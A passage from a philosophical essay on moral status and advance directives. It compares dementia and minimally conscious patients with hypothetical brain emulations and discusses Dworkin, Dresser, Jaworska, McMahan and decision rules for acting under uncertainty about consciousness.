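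Definitions differ so much that the totals are hard to compare. Gallardo, Rudnisky and Coni (2026), in *Lucidity*, cite Suzuki and colleagues, who required an episode to last more than 24 hours. That rule would exclude most of what Kim's caregivers described. Only one of the 443 events that healthcare workers reported to Suzuki's team qualified. Gallardo and colleagues also note that the research lacks brain measurements, so nobody knows what happens in the brain during an episode.

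If even some of these reports are accurate, dementia suppresses some abilities without destroying them, as some of the language was suppressed in the man who began to speak when surgeons stimulated his thalamus. It would then be a mistake to assume that a patient's former abilities are gone for good. The ethical consequences are less clear. Suppose Margo became lucid for twenty minutes and asked to live. Dresser and Jaworska would have a further reason to treat her. Dworkin could refuse to count the request, because he holds that autonomy requires the capacity to structure a continuing life, and that someone who has this capacity only now and then does not have it at all. That position is hard to accept if she understood the question and her answer, because we accept that sort of evidence from anyone else.

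### Deleting an emulation that cannot recognise its family

Dresser mentions proposals to let American doctors give lethal drugs, as Dutch doctors may, to people who asked in advance to die if dementia left them unable to recognise their loved ones. Suppose a woman called Leila leaves a similar instruction, "delete any emulation of me that cannot recognise my family". After her death, engineers run an emulation of her brain that doesn't recognise her husband or daughters. It spends its days in a virtual garden and, when asked, says that it is happy. Assume for the moment that it is conscious, that it is the same person as Leila and that nobody can repair it.

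Its carers should first find out why it fails. If the fault affects only faces, the emulation might still recognize Leila's husband by his voice, and the instruction might not apply. Dworkin himself says that precedent autonomy requires an actual decision made with the present circumstances in mind. Leila was probably thinking of something like late dementia, and may never have considered a fault in how the emulation processes camera images.

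An emulation might also fail to recognise anyone from Leila's past and still reason as well as she did. It could read her instruction, understand why she wrote it, and disagree. On Dworkin's view, this would be like the competent Jehovah's Witness who changes his mind, so the emulation's present choice should prevail. The three philosophers disagree only if the emulation is more widely impaired:

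| Condition of the contented emulation | Dworkin | Dresser | Jaworska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can still run its own life | Respect its present choice | Respect its present choice | Respect its present choice |
| Is too confused to run its life, but values things | Delete it | Keep it running | Keep it running |
| Enjoys things but values nothing | Delete it | Keep it running | Delete it on her 1999 view |

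Jaworska's answer in the last row is not quite settled. In the Stanford entry she argues that a patient's vital interest in survival can outweigh even a serious interest of the earlier person. Her reason is that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life. This argument would favour keeping the emulation running.

Dresser's answer depends most on whether the contentment is real. An emulation whose self-image came from a cheerful woman might say it was happy whatever its condition. If it had something like central pain, its present welfare alone could favour stopping it, and Leila's instruction would be irrelevant. Its carers would therefore need evidence beyond what it said, such as whether it kept returning to the garden when it could do other things instead.

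On Jaworska's view, they would need to know whether the emulation values the garden. They could offer it a choice between a garden that thrives only while the emulation is watching and one that keeps growing in its absence. If it chose the second, gave a reason and was ashamed when it forgot to water the plants, it would show all three of her marks of valuing. If it didn't care what happened while it was away, it might merely enjoy the garden.

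Margo's doctors must either treat her or let her die, but engineers could save an emulation's state and stop it. Sandberg asked in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* whether people should indefinitely store an emulation that could not express its wishes. Storage might satisfy Leila if she objected to living in a diminished state, because the emulation wouldn't be living in that state while stopped. It would also leave time to find a repair, which matters if the ability to recognise her family is only suppressed. But if nobody ever restarts a contented emulation, it loses as much as if someone had deleted it.

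### Whether the original's instruction binds the emulation

So far we have assumed that the emulation is the same person as Leila. The same assumption about a patient with dementia is controversial but natural, since she has the same living body as the person who signed the directive. In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek (2022) asks whether a person with severe dementia is the same person who wrote the directive, whether that person could foresee what dementia would be like, and whether the earlier self has authority over the later one. All three questions are harder to answer for emulations.

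Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not. On a psychological account of identity, a person survives only as long as enough of their memory and personality remains. Patients and the public seem to disagree about how much dementia changes a person. Carter (2024), in *The Person as Environmentally Integrated*, cites a British study in which most respondents with early dementia reported little change in their identity as a whole. In a Northern Irish survey, 75 percent of adults agreed that the person you knew "eventually disappears". An emulation's opinion about its own identity would be weaker evidence, since a copy of Leila's self-image would call itself Leila on any theory of identity.

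Engineers could also run two emulations from the same scan of Leila. If only one recognises her family, the two are different individuals. They can't both be identical to Leila, because then they would be identical to each other. Even if her life has branched and each copy inherits her concerns, a right to govern one's own later life does not obviously extend to two later lives at once.

If the emulation is a different person from Leila, her instruction cannot justify deleting it, any more than a mother's will could justify killing her adult son. If it is a different individual who lacks the capacities of a person, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock would give Leila more say. They hold that someone who turns into a nonperson keeps "something like a property right" over that successor, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford entry objects that this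 is controversial if the successor is conscious. Unlike a corpse, a contented emulation would lose future enjoyment if it were destroyed. If the emulation has no mind, this difficulty does not arise, and her executors could delete the files as they might burn her diaries.

Jeff McMahan's view makes the answer a matter of degree. He argues that a person's self-interested concern for her future should weaken as her psychological connections to it weaken, even if she survives. An emulation that kept Leila's memories, humour and opinions but couldn't recognise faces would be closely connected to her, so her wishes would have considerable weight. They would have much less if it kept little besides her vocabulary. McMahan still gives priority to the earlier person in cases like Rupina's, partly because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on.

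Leila would also know less about her future than Margo did. Dresser recommends that people planning for dementia read what patients have written about living with it. No emulation has written such an account, so any forecast would be a guess. The forecast would matter less if Leila's reason was to spare her daughters the sight of a mother who didn't know them. They could then tell the carers whether they wanted to be spared.

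Leila's authority is clearest before any emulation runs. She can refuse to let anyone scan her brain without wronging an emulation, because none exists yet. She might also try to allow the model to be run only if it will recognise her family. But engineers might have to run the whole model to find out, and by then there might already be someone who could be wronged. Testing separate parts, such as the regions that process faces, would reduce this risk without removing it.

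### Sudden, gradual and original loss

Margo's dementia came on gradually. In its early stages she could have reread her directive, talked to other patients and revoked it if she had changed her mind. Leaving it in place would be some evidence that she still agreed with it. An emulation that is impaired from its first moment never has this chance to reconsider.

Dworkin distinguishes a person who has become demented from one who was born so, and only the first has earlier decisions to respect. An emulation that was faulty from the start could fit either case. If it is Leila, she was once competent and has suddenly lost that competence, as if she had had a stroke during the scan. If it is a new individual, it has never been competent, and the usual rule for such patients is to decide by their best interests, because they made no earlier choices to follow. Emma, the emulation averaged from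 thousands of volunteers, would clearly be a new individual. No single volunteer's instructions could count as hers, and the volunteers might have left conflicting ones.

Dresser's optimism about dementia relies partly on patients' getting used to a different life, which an emulation with frozen connections might never do. But it could keep the values Leila had already formed, just as Hawkins supposes that Rupina keeps hers although she no longer forms new ones. It might then share Leila's horror at not knowing her own children. If it understood her instruction and agreed with it, past and present wishes would coincide, and the conflict that Dworkin and Dresser disagree about would not arise.

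An emulation might instead work well at first and deteriorate over a long run, because its connections change or small errors accumulate. It would resemble a patient with dementia more closely, and before it declined it could confirm, amend or cancel Leila's instruction. Its own instructions would have more authority over its later states than Leila's, since nobody would need to settle whether a scanned brain and a program are the same person. Even a decline that was slow for the emulation could look sudden to its family, because at 100 times normal speed it would live through ten years in about five weeks.

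If engineers had regularly saved the emulation's state, they could look for when it stopped valuing its family's company. On Franklin-Hall's view, the important question would be whether the emulation could still understand that value when it gave it up. Doctors can rarely establish this about a patient. Engineers could restart a state saved just before the change and ask, although this would mean creating another emulation to question.

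They could also restore the sound state and discard the later one. This would make the case more like that of the deranged Jehovah's Witness, since the restored emulation might be appalled by what it had become. But the Witness keeps the rest of his life when he recovers, while an emulation restored to a state from ten years earlier would lose every friendship and interest it had formed since. If the later emulation valued its garden and wanted to keep tending it, restoring the earlier one would destroy what Jaworska thinks its carers should protect.

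## Reduced capacity and moral status

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about what doctors owe Margo, but all three assume that doctors can wrong her. Whether anyone could wrong an emulation with the same deficits is much less clear, and depends on which property gives Margo moral status. The argument from patients to emulations did not identify that property, and philosophers have proposed several candidates.

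Most of the debate is about full moral status, which nearly everyone grants to healthy human adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes it mainly as a very strong presumption against killing someone, experimenting on them or making them suffer, even to benefit other people. Some philosophers also include strong reasons to help those who have full status and to treat them fairly. A being can also have a lower status. Many people think, for example, that a rabbit matters for its own sake but that medical research can justify killing it.

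The table shows what the main accounts imply. The last column assumes that the emulation can feel, which is itself in dispute.

| What status depends on | Minimally conscious patient | Person with advanced dementia | Emulation with the same deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Equal consideration | Equal consideration | Equal consideration |
| Self-awareness or rationality | Full only if she has more abilities than she can show | Less than full | Same as a patient with those abilities |
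| Human birth | Full, at least for other humans | Full, at least for other humans | None on this ground |
| Belonging to a kind that normally reasons | Full | Full | Depends on which kind it belongs to |
| Healthy development (Hershenov) | Full | Full | Some interests, but perhaps none in repair |
| Relationships of care (Carter) | Full if she can respond to people at all | Full | Full if it can respond and shares a life with people |
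| Self-awareness, and below that the strength of one's interests (McMahan) | Varies with her remaining abilities | Less than full, with a weak interest in living on | Same as a patient with those abilities and prospects |

### Sentience and higher capacities

*The Moral Status and Welfare of Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative* (Graham, 2016) argues that sentience is enough for moral status. A being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and people who disregard them wrong it. Minimally conscious patients probably qualify. *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients* (Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues, 2009) cites a brain-imaging study which strongly suggests that these patients feel pain, although most cannot say so. People with advanced dementia who enjoy food or flinch from a needle qualify too. An emulation that could feel would qualify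 for the same reason, regardless of what it was made of or how little it remembered.

Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that it is a mistake to match degrees of consciousness to degrees of moral status. The paper is about lab-grown clusters of human brain cells, but a similar caution applies to patients, since a woman who is barely aware of her surroundings may still be in severe pain.

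The usual objection to basing moral status on sentience is that it doesn't distinguish people from animals. Peter Singer accepts this and holds that a given amount of suffering counts equally whoever feels it. He can still say that killing an ordinary adult is worse than killing a mouse, because the adult has plans and expectations to lose. But this doesn't explain why most people would protect a severely impaired human much more strongly than a dog with similar abilities, since the two have similar interests.

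Other philosophers require more than sentience for full status. Kant held that people have dignity because they can set their own ends by reasoning. Michael Tooley emphasises awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of experience. Molaison could reason, so on Kant's view his amnesia didn't lower his status, and the man who answered questions in Monti's scanner may also have qualified. A woman with advanced dementia who no longer has any idea of her past or future would not meet Tooley's requirement. Matthews (2024) warns in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics* that many people wrongly believe this loss happens soon after diagnosis, although most people with Alzheimer's disease, including some in the moderate stage, keep many of the relevant abilities.

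On these accounts, it doesn't matter what a being is made of, so an emulation would have the same moral status as a patient with the same abilities. But reasoning and self-awareness come in degrees, and it is hard to explain why a slight difference near a threshold should matter so much when large differences above it don't matter at all. This problem would be worse with emulations, because engineers might move one back and forth across the threshold by changing a single setting, and it would be strange if its right not to be killed came and went each time.

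According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how to defend the view that the woman with dementia keeps the moral status she had when she was well. Even if the view is true, it would support a claim to that status only for an emulation that was the same person as the original.

### The argument from marginal cases

Philosophers test claims about mental abilities and status with what they call the argument from marginal cases, which compares some severely disabled humans with animals. Some critics find the comparison offensive and unnecessary. In one common form it runs:

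1. An individual's moral status depends only on its own mental abilities.
2. Some humans have mental abilities no greater than those of some animals.
3. So those humans have no higher status than those animals.
4. Those humans have full moral status.
5. So those animals have full moral status too.

Premise 1 rules out appeals to species or family. McMahan defends premise 2 by arguing that mental abilities develop gradually before and after birth, so in some people development has probably stopped before the relevant abilities appeared. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, sees no reason to assume that any human being is so impaired. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, relatives and carers often report recognising more interests and moods in a person who had seemed unresponsive as they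 spend more time together. Premise 4 fits ordinary practice, in which researchers may not enrol a severely disabled person in a dangerous experiment that offers her no benefit but do carry out such experiments on monkeys.

Some defenders of animal rights accept the conclusion. McMahan thinks people should bring their views about animals and about severely impaired humans closer together, mostly by giving animals more protection. This means giving up part of premise 4, and many people would rather doubt the argument. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas say they are more confident that all humans are moral equals than they could be in any argument against it. Their critics reply that people have been confident about moral status before and were wrong.

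The argument is usually about people who were born with a disability or acquired one very early. Stroke and dementia raise the question of whether a person can keep moral status after losing the abilities that gave rise to it. But premise 1 matters for every patient in this comparison, because if only mental abilities count, an emulation with a patient's abilities has the patient's status. Anyone who rejects premise 1 to avoid the conclusion about animals has to say what else counts and whether an emulation has it.

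### Whether an emulation belongs to the human kind

The most common reason for rejecting premise 1 is that a human who can't reason still belongs to a kind of being that normally can. T. M. Scanlon suggests that we owe justification to all beings of such a kind. On this view, humans would still be such a kind if an epidemic left most people unable to reason, because the norm isn't a statistical average. An impaired member of a species of intelligent Martians would also have full status.

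McMahan objects that facts about what some individuals can do don't determine how we should treat others who can't. Some philosophers answer that "human being" is already a moral concept. On their view, learning the concept includes learning that humans have names and that nobody eats them. People don't first classify a creature biologically and then work out what they owe it.

Scanlon gives a second reason, which he calls the tie of birth. Humans have reason to treat anyone born to a human as one of themselves. This tie protects minimally conscious patients and people with dementia, but it is a reason only for humans, so Martians would not share it.

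An emulation has no human mother, so it has no tie of birth to other humans, but it might still be closely connected to the person it was copied from. Leila's daughters could reasonably feel more kinship with a faulty emulation of their mother than with a stranger. That feeling may explain why they would treat it as one of the family, but it doesn't show that strangers must do the same.

The argument from normal abilities might cover an emulation, because it doesn't mention birth or biology. But it is hard to say which kind the emulation belongs to. It is a computer program, a brain emulation and an emulation of a human brain. Programs don't normally reason as people do, while an accurate emulation of a human brain presumably would. Biology gives a reason to classify a patient as human and not merely as a mammal, but nothing comparable settles how to classify software. If the engineers' intentions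 settled it, a company could lower the moral status of its emulations by deliberately building them without memory or reason, because they would then belong to a kind that normally lacks those abilities. It seems better to take the norm from the original person, but this assumes that a copy of a human mind inherits the human norm, which is in dispute.

Some accounts base moral status on what an individual could have been. Shelley Kagan and Jonathan Surovell argue that beings who had, or could have had, the mental abilities of a typical human are the moral equals of typical humans. A faulty emulation would fit this description unusually well, since a better image of a few brain sections might have given it the missing ability. David DeGrazia asks why bad luck should confer status, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such status to "a consolation prize for a near miss". Matthew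 Liao instead grounds moral status in having the genetic basis for moral agency. Severely impaired humans usually have this basis, as do nearly all human embryos, but an emulation has no genes unless its makers simulate them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes another proposal, on which the most impaired human would still be herself if future technology gave her the ability to reason, but a cat given human reason would no longer be the same being. An emulation might also remain itself after engineers corrected a faulty setting. But the proposal depends on the idea that a being can't survive a change of natural kind, and an emulation may have no natural kind. Engineers could also alter an emulated cat a few neurons at a time until it reasoned like a person, and it is unclear at which step the original cat would cease to exist.

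Those who treat "human being" as a moral concept have the least definite answer, because the concept developed in a world without emulations and doesn't settle in advance whether it applies to them. For the philosopher Stephen Mulhall, to see someone as human is to see a fellow creature who shares a common life of language and culture. An emulation that teased its daughters and remembered their birthdays would share some of that life, and people might come to call it a human being. A silent emulation on a company's server would share almost none of it.

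### An interest in health

*Death, Dignity, and Moral Status* (Hershenov) keeps the idea that a patient's kind matters but bases it on health. Hershenov imagines a scarce serum that could either restore reason to brain-damaged adults or give it for the first time to healthy kittens, and thinks the adults should surely get it. If status depended only on present abilities, a kitten and an adult with a similar mind would have similar claims. Hershenov's explanation is that every living thing has an interest in developing healthily, even if it can't think about it. For a human, health includes a mind capable of reason and love, so a human loses far more through disease or death than a kitten does. Grass also has an interest in sunlight, but it has little to lose because its future isn't worth much.

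This view gives full protection to minimally conscious patients, people with advanced dementia, patients in a coma and human fetuses. Hershenov concludes that it would be wrong to kill patients with dementia who want to go on living, regardless of their advance directives. The argument assumes that a mindless organism can have well-being, which many philosophers deny. Hershenov replies that otherwise we couldn't explain how falling into a coma harms someone. But a coma could harm her by depriving her of the good life she would have had, even if a comatose body has no well-being.

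An emulation's moral status depends heavily on whether it is conscious. Hershenov is open to conscious beings that aren't made of living matter having interests of their own, but holds that a mindless thing must be alive to have any, because an artefact's function depends on its users. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that a family has turned into a clothes rack isn't malfunctioning when it can no longer clean carpets. On this view, an emulation with no experiences would have no interests, whereas a patient in a permanent coma would still have full moral status.

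A conscious emulation could have an interest in avoiding pain. It is less clear that it would have an interest in recovering a lost ability it didn't miss, because software may not have health. Suppose engineers had time either to repair a faulty emulation of Leila or to give an emulated kitten the ability to reason. Many people would probably choose Leila. If the interest in health that Hershenov describes doesn't apply to software, something else must explain that choice, such as loyalty to a particular woman. That loyalty might also explain part of the reaction to the serum.

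### Relationships of care

Kittay rejects the search for a mental ability that qualifies someone as a person. She argues that our duties to one another arise from networks of relationships, and that her daughter belongs to such a network as fully as anyone. Carter thinks this doesn't explain why relationships matter so much morally, and looks for the explanation in how people think. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that when a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook as others rely on memory, his mind extends into the notebook. Carter argues that moral thinking depends in a similar way on language, tools and customs that people develop together. On Carter's view, anyone who is present in that shared environment, in the right kind of relationship with others, is a person.

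Being present in a relationship is enough for moral status, so nobody has to perform well in it. But the relationship must run both ways, which requires some minimal ability to detect and respond to other people. Carter cites evidence that this ability survives to some degree in every form of dementia. A minimally conscious woman who follows her daughter with her eyes seems to have it too. It is less clear whether a patient who shows no response of any kind has it. A car doesn't qualify, however much its owner loves it, but a dog might, which Carter accepts.

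An emulation could be a person on this account without being biological. One that recognised its family's voices would be in much the same position as a grandmother with dementia. The account is less satisfactory for an emulation that engineers run in secret, because if status depends on relationships, they could avoid creating a person by never letting anyone talk to it. The emulation would then be unprotected when it most needed protection.

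Carter faces a similar objection about peoples who have no contact with the rest of the world. Carter replies that they are persons to one another, and that we can recognise them as people who would be persons to us if we were suitably related. The first part of the reply doesn't help a solitary emulation. The second might, but if it is enough that someone could take part in a relationship, personhood depends mostly on the ability to take part, and the account becomes much closer to those it was meant to replace.

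### McMahan and the interest in living on

McMahan combines two of these ideas. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he argues that beings with the higher mental capacities of persons are owed respect, so that killing one is equally wrong whether she is clever or dull, old or young. Below that threshold, the wrongness of killing depends mainly on the victim's interests at the time, and in particular on what he calls her time-relative interest in continuing to live. Roughly,

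strength of interest in living on = value of the future life × strength of the psychological connection to it

The connection consists of memories, intentions, beliefs, character traits and the like that link a person now with herself later. Suppose a healthy woman's remaining life is worth 20 units to her and her connection to it is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her interest in living on is the product, 18. A contented woman with advanced dementia might have a remaining life worth 4 units and a connection of 0.2, so her interest is 0.8. McMahan does not use such a scale and the figures are invented, but they show how someone can be happy and still have only a weak interest in living on.

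On this account, minimally conscious patients would vary greatly in moral status. One who thinks clearly but can barely move might have the status of a person. Another who has only scattered moments of awareness might have little connecting those moments. The account doesn't depend on living cells, so emulations would vary in the same way.

An emulation with frozen neural connections doesn't fit the pattern of dementia, however. By tomorrow it will have forgotten today, which weakens its psychological link to its future self. But its old memories, opinions and affections will be exactly the same, because its connections can't change. It might therefore be more closely linked to its future self in character than a healthy person is, but less closely in memory. The strength of its interest in living on would depend on how much weight each kind of link deserves.

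McMahan's view is hardest to accept when a severely impaired person wants to live. Her interest in living might be weak by his measure, even though she may want to live as strongly as anyone. His view also gives impaired humans and animals with similar minds similar protection, apart from what relatives are owed. He takes this as a reason to rethink the ordinary view, but others reject his view because of it.

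### When consciousness is a reason to let someone die

Two beings can have equal moral status even if there is much more reason to save one of them from death. McMahan and Singer think death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for ordinary adult humans. That difference alone doesn't show that the animals have lower status, because it might only reflect how much each would gain from being saved. Similarly, someone can grant a patient full status and still ask whether living longer would be good for her.

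In *Brain damage and the moral significance of consciousness* (2009), Kahane and Savulescu question the assumption that evidence of consciousness in a vegetative patient is always a reason to keep the patient alive. They think phenomenal consciousness is the morally relevant kind, and that having it may strengthen the case against preserving a patient's life, perhaps most of all when the patient can still think well.

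According to *The ethical relevance of the unconscious* (Farisco and Evers, 2017), Kahane and Savulescu distinguish three kinds of interest: in feeling well, in getting what one wants, and in having things that make a life meaningful, such as friendship and achievement. On Kahane and Savulescu's view, all three depend on consciousness. A patient who has permanently lost it can no longer suffer. One who is conscious but can't communicate may be in pain, may want things that nobody brings her, and may have lost most of what gave her life meaning. If she thinks clearly, she may also understand her situation. In their paper with Wilkinson, Kahane and Savulescu describe that situation as worse than the worst solitary confinement.

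Wilkinson and colleagues also list reasons why consciousness might favour continuing treatment. A conscious patient might enjoy her family's company, activity on a scan might predict some recovery, and she might one day be able to give her own opinion through a scanner.

*Moral Conflict in the Minimally Conscious State* (Shepherd 2016) describes a 2011 English court case about M, a woman whose brain was damaged by a viral infection when she was 43. Doctors believed for nearly four years that she was vegetative. Her family asked the court to let them stop treatment, as she had often said she would want, and a new examination then found that she was minimally conscious. Carers testified that she was in pain when they changed her incontinence pad, wept at certain songs and was distressed by a wedding video, but also that she tapped her wrist to fast music, relaxed when someone massaged her hands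 and seemed to enjoy the garden. The court refused the family's request, partly because of these good experiences and the prospect of more. People could agree that M had moral status and still disagree about whether she should go on living.

Shepherd distinguishes the well-being a patient has from the well-being she could have. Of two patients with identical injuries, one might lie neglected in an uncomfortable bed and the other receive excellent care. An emulation's circumstances may be easier to improve than a patient's. If engineers found that a silent emulation was conscious, any misery might come more from its lack of a voice or its empty virtual room than from its damaged brain, and they could try to change those conditions first.

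### What covertly aware patients may still have

Graham's 2016 thesis rejects the argument that covertly aware patients are faring so badly that others may have a duty to end their lives, on the grounds that nobody knows enough about their experiences. In *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, Graham tries to fill part of this gap in knowledge by working out what the patients' brain scans imply about their remaining abilities.

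One man, whom doctors had thought vegetative for 12 years, answered 12 questions correctly over several sessions. He gave his carer's name, which he could have learned only after his injury, so he could apparently form new memories. He also indicated that he wasn't in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

Another patient had been unresponsive for 16 years when researchers showed him a short suspense film in a scanner. In healthy viewers, activity rose and fell together in brain regions that handle sight and sound and in frontal and parietal regions used for planning and following a plot. The patient's activity followed a very similar course. Graham infers that the patient could probably follow a story, guess what the characters were thinking and feel some of the suspense. Healthy viewers also showed stronger activity when a child in the film pointed a gun at a person than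 at a mirror, which Graham takes as a sign that such patients may still be able to value things.

The hockey answer is good evidence about that man's life because he gave it himself. The film result is more indirect, since similar brain activity need not mean a similar experience, and what healthy viewers feel about a gun shows only what the patient might feel. Both men were also among the most capable patients researchers have found, so their cases don't show what life is like for someone who can follow a command but can't answer a question.

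Graham also argues that those who think patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state would be better off dead must produce the evidence, since ending someone's life usually harms them, and that so far they haven't. In one survey, 82 percent of healthcare professionals said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a vegetative state, and 62 percent said the same about a minimally conscious state. But Graham and Dresser both observe that healthy people often misjudge life with an illness or injury. Graham adds that they think only about what would change and don't expect to adapt.

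This is a good reason to distrust a quick judgement that such a life isn't worth living, but it works less well as a rule for every case. Keeping a person alive in constant misery also harms them, and when nobody can find out which harm is occurring, it isn't obvious that only one side should have to prove its case. The pessimists might have a stronger case about an emulation with frozen connections, since it might never adapt.

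### Does ethics overrate consciousness?

All of this treats a patient's conscious life as what matters most. The philosopher Michele Farisco calls that bias "consciousness-centrism" in BioEdge's *We need a more comprehensive ethics of disorders of consciousness*. In experiments, people who saw a happy face too briefly to notice it were more likely to like an unfamiliar Chinese character shown next. Farisco concludes that some emotions are unconscious, so an unaware patient might also have good and bad emotions.

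Farisco and Kathinka Evers give two arguments for taking the unconscious into account. The strong argument is that consciousness matters because it makes things like well-being and interests possible. The unconscious brain can also evaluate events, pursue goals and react emotionally, so it should matter for the same reason. The weak argument is that conscious and unconscious processes shape each other, so if one matters the other does too. They want doctors to look for unconscious reactions and, for example, to use touch or music that seems to produce good ones. They don't conclude that an unaware patient's life is necessarily worth preserving.

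The obvious reply is that an emotion nobody feels isn't good or bad for anyone. Kahane and Savulescu say it would be odd to call a life good if there was "absolutely nothing it was like to live that life". Shepherd also holds that without consciousness a life can't go well or badly from the subject's own point of view. The experiment with faces doesn't undermine this, because the people in it were awake and the hidden face mattered to them by affecting what they later felt. Farisco and Evers suggest that there is something it is like to be an unaware subject, but their example of two people whose brains react differently to the same music shows only that unconscious reactions differ between individuals.

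Their weak argument supports paying attention to unconscious processes, but only for the sake of the conscious life they affect. A patient's blood supply also affects her conscious life, and doctors look after it for her sake, not for its own. The effect on conscious life is still a good reason to play the music to a patient who may wake up or is sometimes aware.

If the strong argument were right, a faulty emulation that felt nothing would still deserve moral consideration as long as it could evaluate events and pursue goals. The same might be true of the Doom project's fly model, or of any program that learns from rewards. Farisco and Evers would have to explain why unconscious evaluation matters morally in a patient but not in a program that recommends films.

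A different criticism accepts that experience matters but doubts that doctors should rely on finding it. Fischer and Truog, in *The Problems With Fixating on Consciousness in Disorders of Consciousness*, argue that the line between conscious and unconscious patients isn't tenable, because consciousness is not all-or-nothing and doctors often can't know which side a patient is on. McAdams, Conley and Donovan, in *Cogitas Ergo Es?*, support Fischer and Truog's proposal to base decisions on what doctors can observe and on the patient's values. That could work well for patients, since everyone agrees they are people whose values count. It would be less useful for an emulation, because whether it has values of its own would be part of the dispute. Suffering also matters no less for being hard to detect.

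A being might also have a claim against destruction without having experiences. Shepherd describes the view of Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Franklin Miller, who argue that killing is wrong because it takes away all of the victim's abilities. Someone who accepts this might object to deleting an emulation that could reason, plan and talk, even if it felt nothing. But deleting a chess program also destroys all its abilities, and few people think this wrongs the program. Anyone who applies the view to emulations would have to say which abilities count, and why they count if nothing experiences using them.

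## Acting under uncertainty about consciousness

Doctors have to decide whether to give an unresponsive patient pain relief before anyone can tell whether she feels pain. The official medical position used to be that she doesn't. Many specialists now say that doctors should presume she might. The people running a faulty emulation would face a similar decision with much less evidence.

### From "insensate" to presumed conscious

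In 1994 a task force of American medical societies stated that vegetative patients "are unaware and insensate". It reasoned that conscious pain depends on links between the parietal cortex and other cortical areas, and that these patients had lost the necessary capacity. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Birch considers this view reasonable but objects to the task force's confidence, since the search for the brain basis of consciousness had barely begun. In 2007 the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and colleagues argued that basic feelings arise in the midbrain, which often still works in these patients. If they are right, a patient could suffer after losing every ability that tests for covert awareness look for.

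Kate Bainbridge was 26 when inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Staff presumed she was unconscious. Once she could use a keyboard, she wrote that suction through her mouth had been frightening and painful, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. She had also wondered why she never ate, because nobody had told her about her feeding tube. Her account shows that staff were wrong about her, though one case can't show how often this presumption is wrong.

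Official advice has since changed. In 2020 the Royal College of Physicians, which publishes the UK guidelines on these patients, told clinicians to treat grimacing, moaning and groaning as signs of discomfort, "at least until there is clear evidence to the contrary". Birch would drop that qualification, because nobody knows what such evidence would look like. He would also phase out the vegetative and minimally conscious categories in treatment and in law, though he accepts that they may help to predict recovery.

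A rule based on grimaces doesn't help a patient who is too paralysed to grimace. Hawkins recommends that doctors strongly consider preventive pain relief for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, including those who fail a brain-imaging test, because the tests miss so many conscious patients. The drugs can make a patient less alert, which may hinder her rehabilitation, so doctors need to review the decision as her condition changes. Talking to her has almost no downside. In several studies that Hawkins cites, familiar voices or stories from patients' own lives increased activity in the cortex and were sometimes associated with better recovery, so talking might help even a patient who isn't conscious at the time.

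### Mistakes in both directions

In *Should We Treat Vegetative and Minimally Conscious Patients as Persons?* (2017), the philosopher Matthew Braddock argues that, while so much is uncertain, people should treat both groups as persons and not only relieve their pain. He calls this principle precautionary personhood. He considers the argument that vegetative patients lack the full moral status of persons, but answers that doctors are too unsure about who is really vegetative for it to succeed. The philosopher Neil Levy has suggested that diagnostic errors make no difference because minimally conscious patients probably aren't persons either. Braddock finds reasons to doubt this too.

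Hawkins supports the principle because denying a conscious person's personhood is morally worse than attributing personhood to someone unconscious. This argument is convincing as a reason to relieve pain or explain a procedure, but less convincing as a reason to grant everything that full moral status might bring, such as a claim to an intensive-care bed that another patient needs.

In the 1950s, Richard Rudner introduced the idea of inductive risk, which is that the evidence people should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. *Inference and Inductive Risk in Disorders of Consciousness* (Johnson 2016) applies this idea to brain-injured patients, and a later chapter, *Inference and Inductive Risk*, derives the principle that the more serious the ethical risk, the less risk of factual error doctors may take. *The Ethics of Uncertainty*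 (Johnson 2021) therefore gives less weight than Braddock does to whether these patients are persons, and more to the risk of error, respect for autonomy, and justice, which includes the duties doctors have because their word carries special authority.

If doctors wrongly conclude that a patient has no prospect of waking, they may withdraw treatment, and she may die before anyone can discover the mistake. *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (Birch 2023) cites a Canadian study in which the withdrawal of treatment accounted for 70.2 percent of hospital deaths after traumatic brain injury. Wrongly concluding that she is conscious can also do grave harm. Her family might prolong treatment for years, or they might end it, because some families fear above all that the patient is living in torment.

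Researchers choose between these mistakes when they set a statistical cut-off. In 2019 Jan Claassen and colleagues used software to guess from EEG which command each of 104 patients had just heard. It did better than chance for 16. With their cut-off, about five patients would have passed by luck even if nobody had been responding. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients who were responding. Birch wants doctors to give families a probability that reflects the patient's own values. A reply, *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, argues that those values should guide what people do about the evidence, but not how they gather it.

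### A threshold for each precaution

A simple rule from decision theory keeps the evidence and the values apart. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is conscious. Let C be the cost of taking a precaution if she is not conscious, and H the harm of omitting it if she is. Omitting the precaution has an expected loss of *p* × H, and taking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C. Taking it is therefore better when

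*p* × H > (1 − *p*) × C

which rearranges to

*p* > C / (C + H)

The evidence determines *p*, while values determine the cost C and the harm H. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent, if the harm is 20 times the cost, and 50 percent if the two are equal. The table's figures are invented, but they show how the threshold varies with the precaution.

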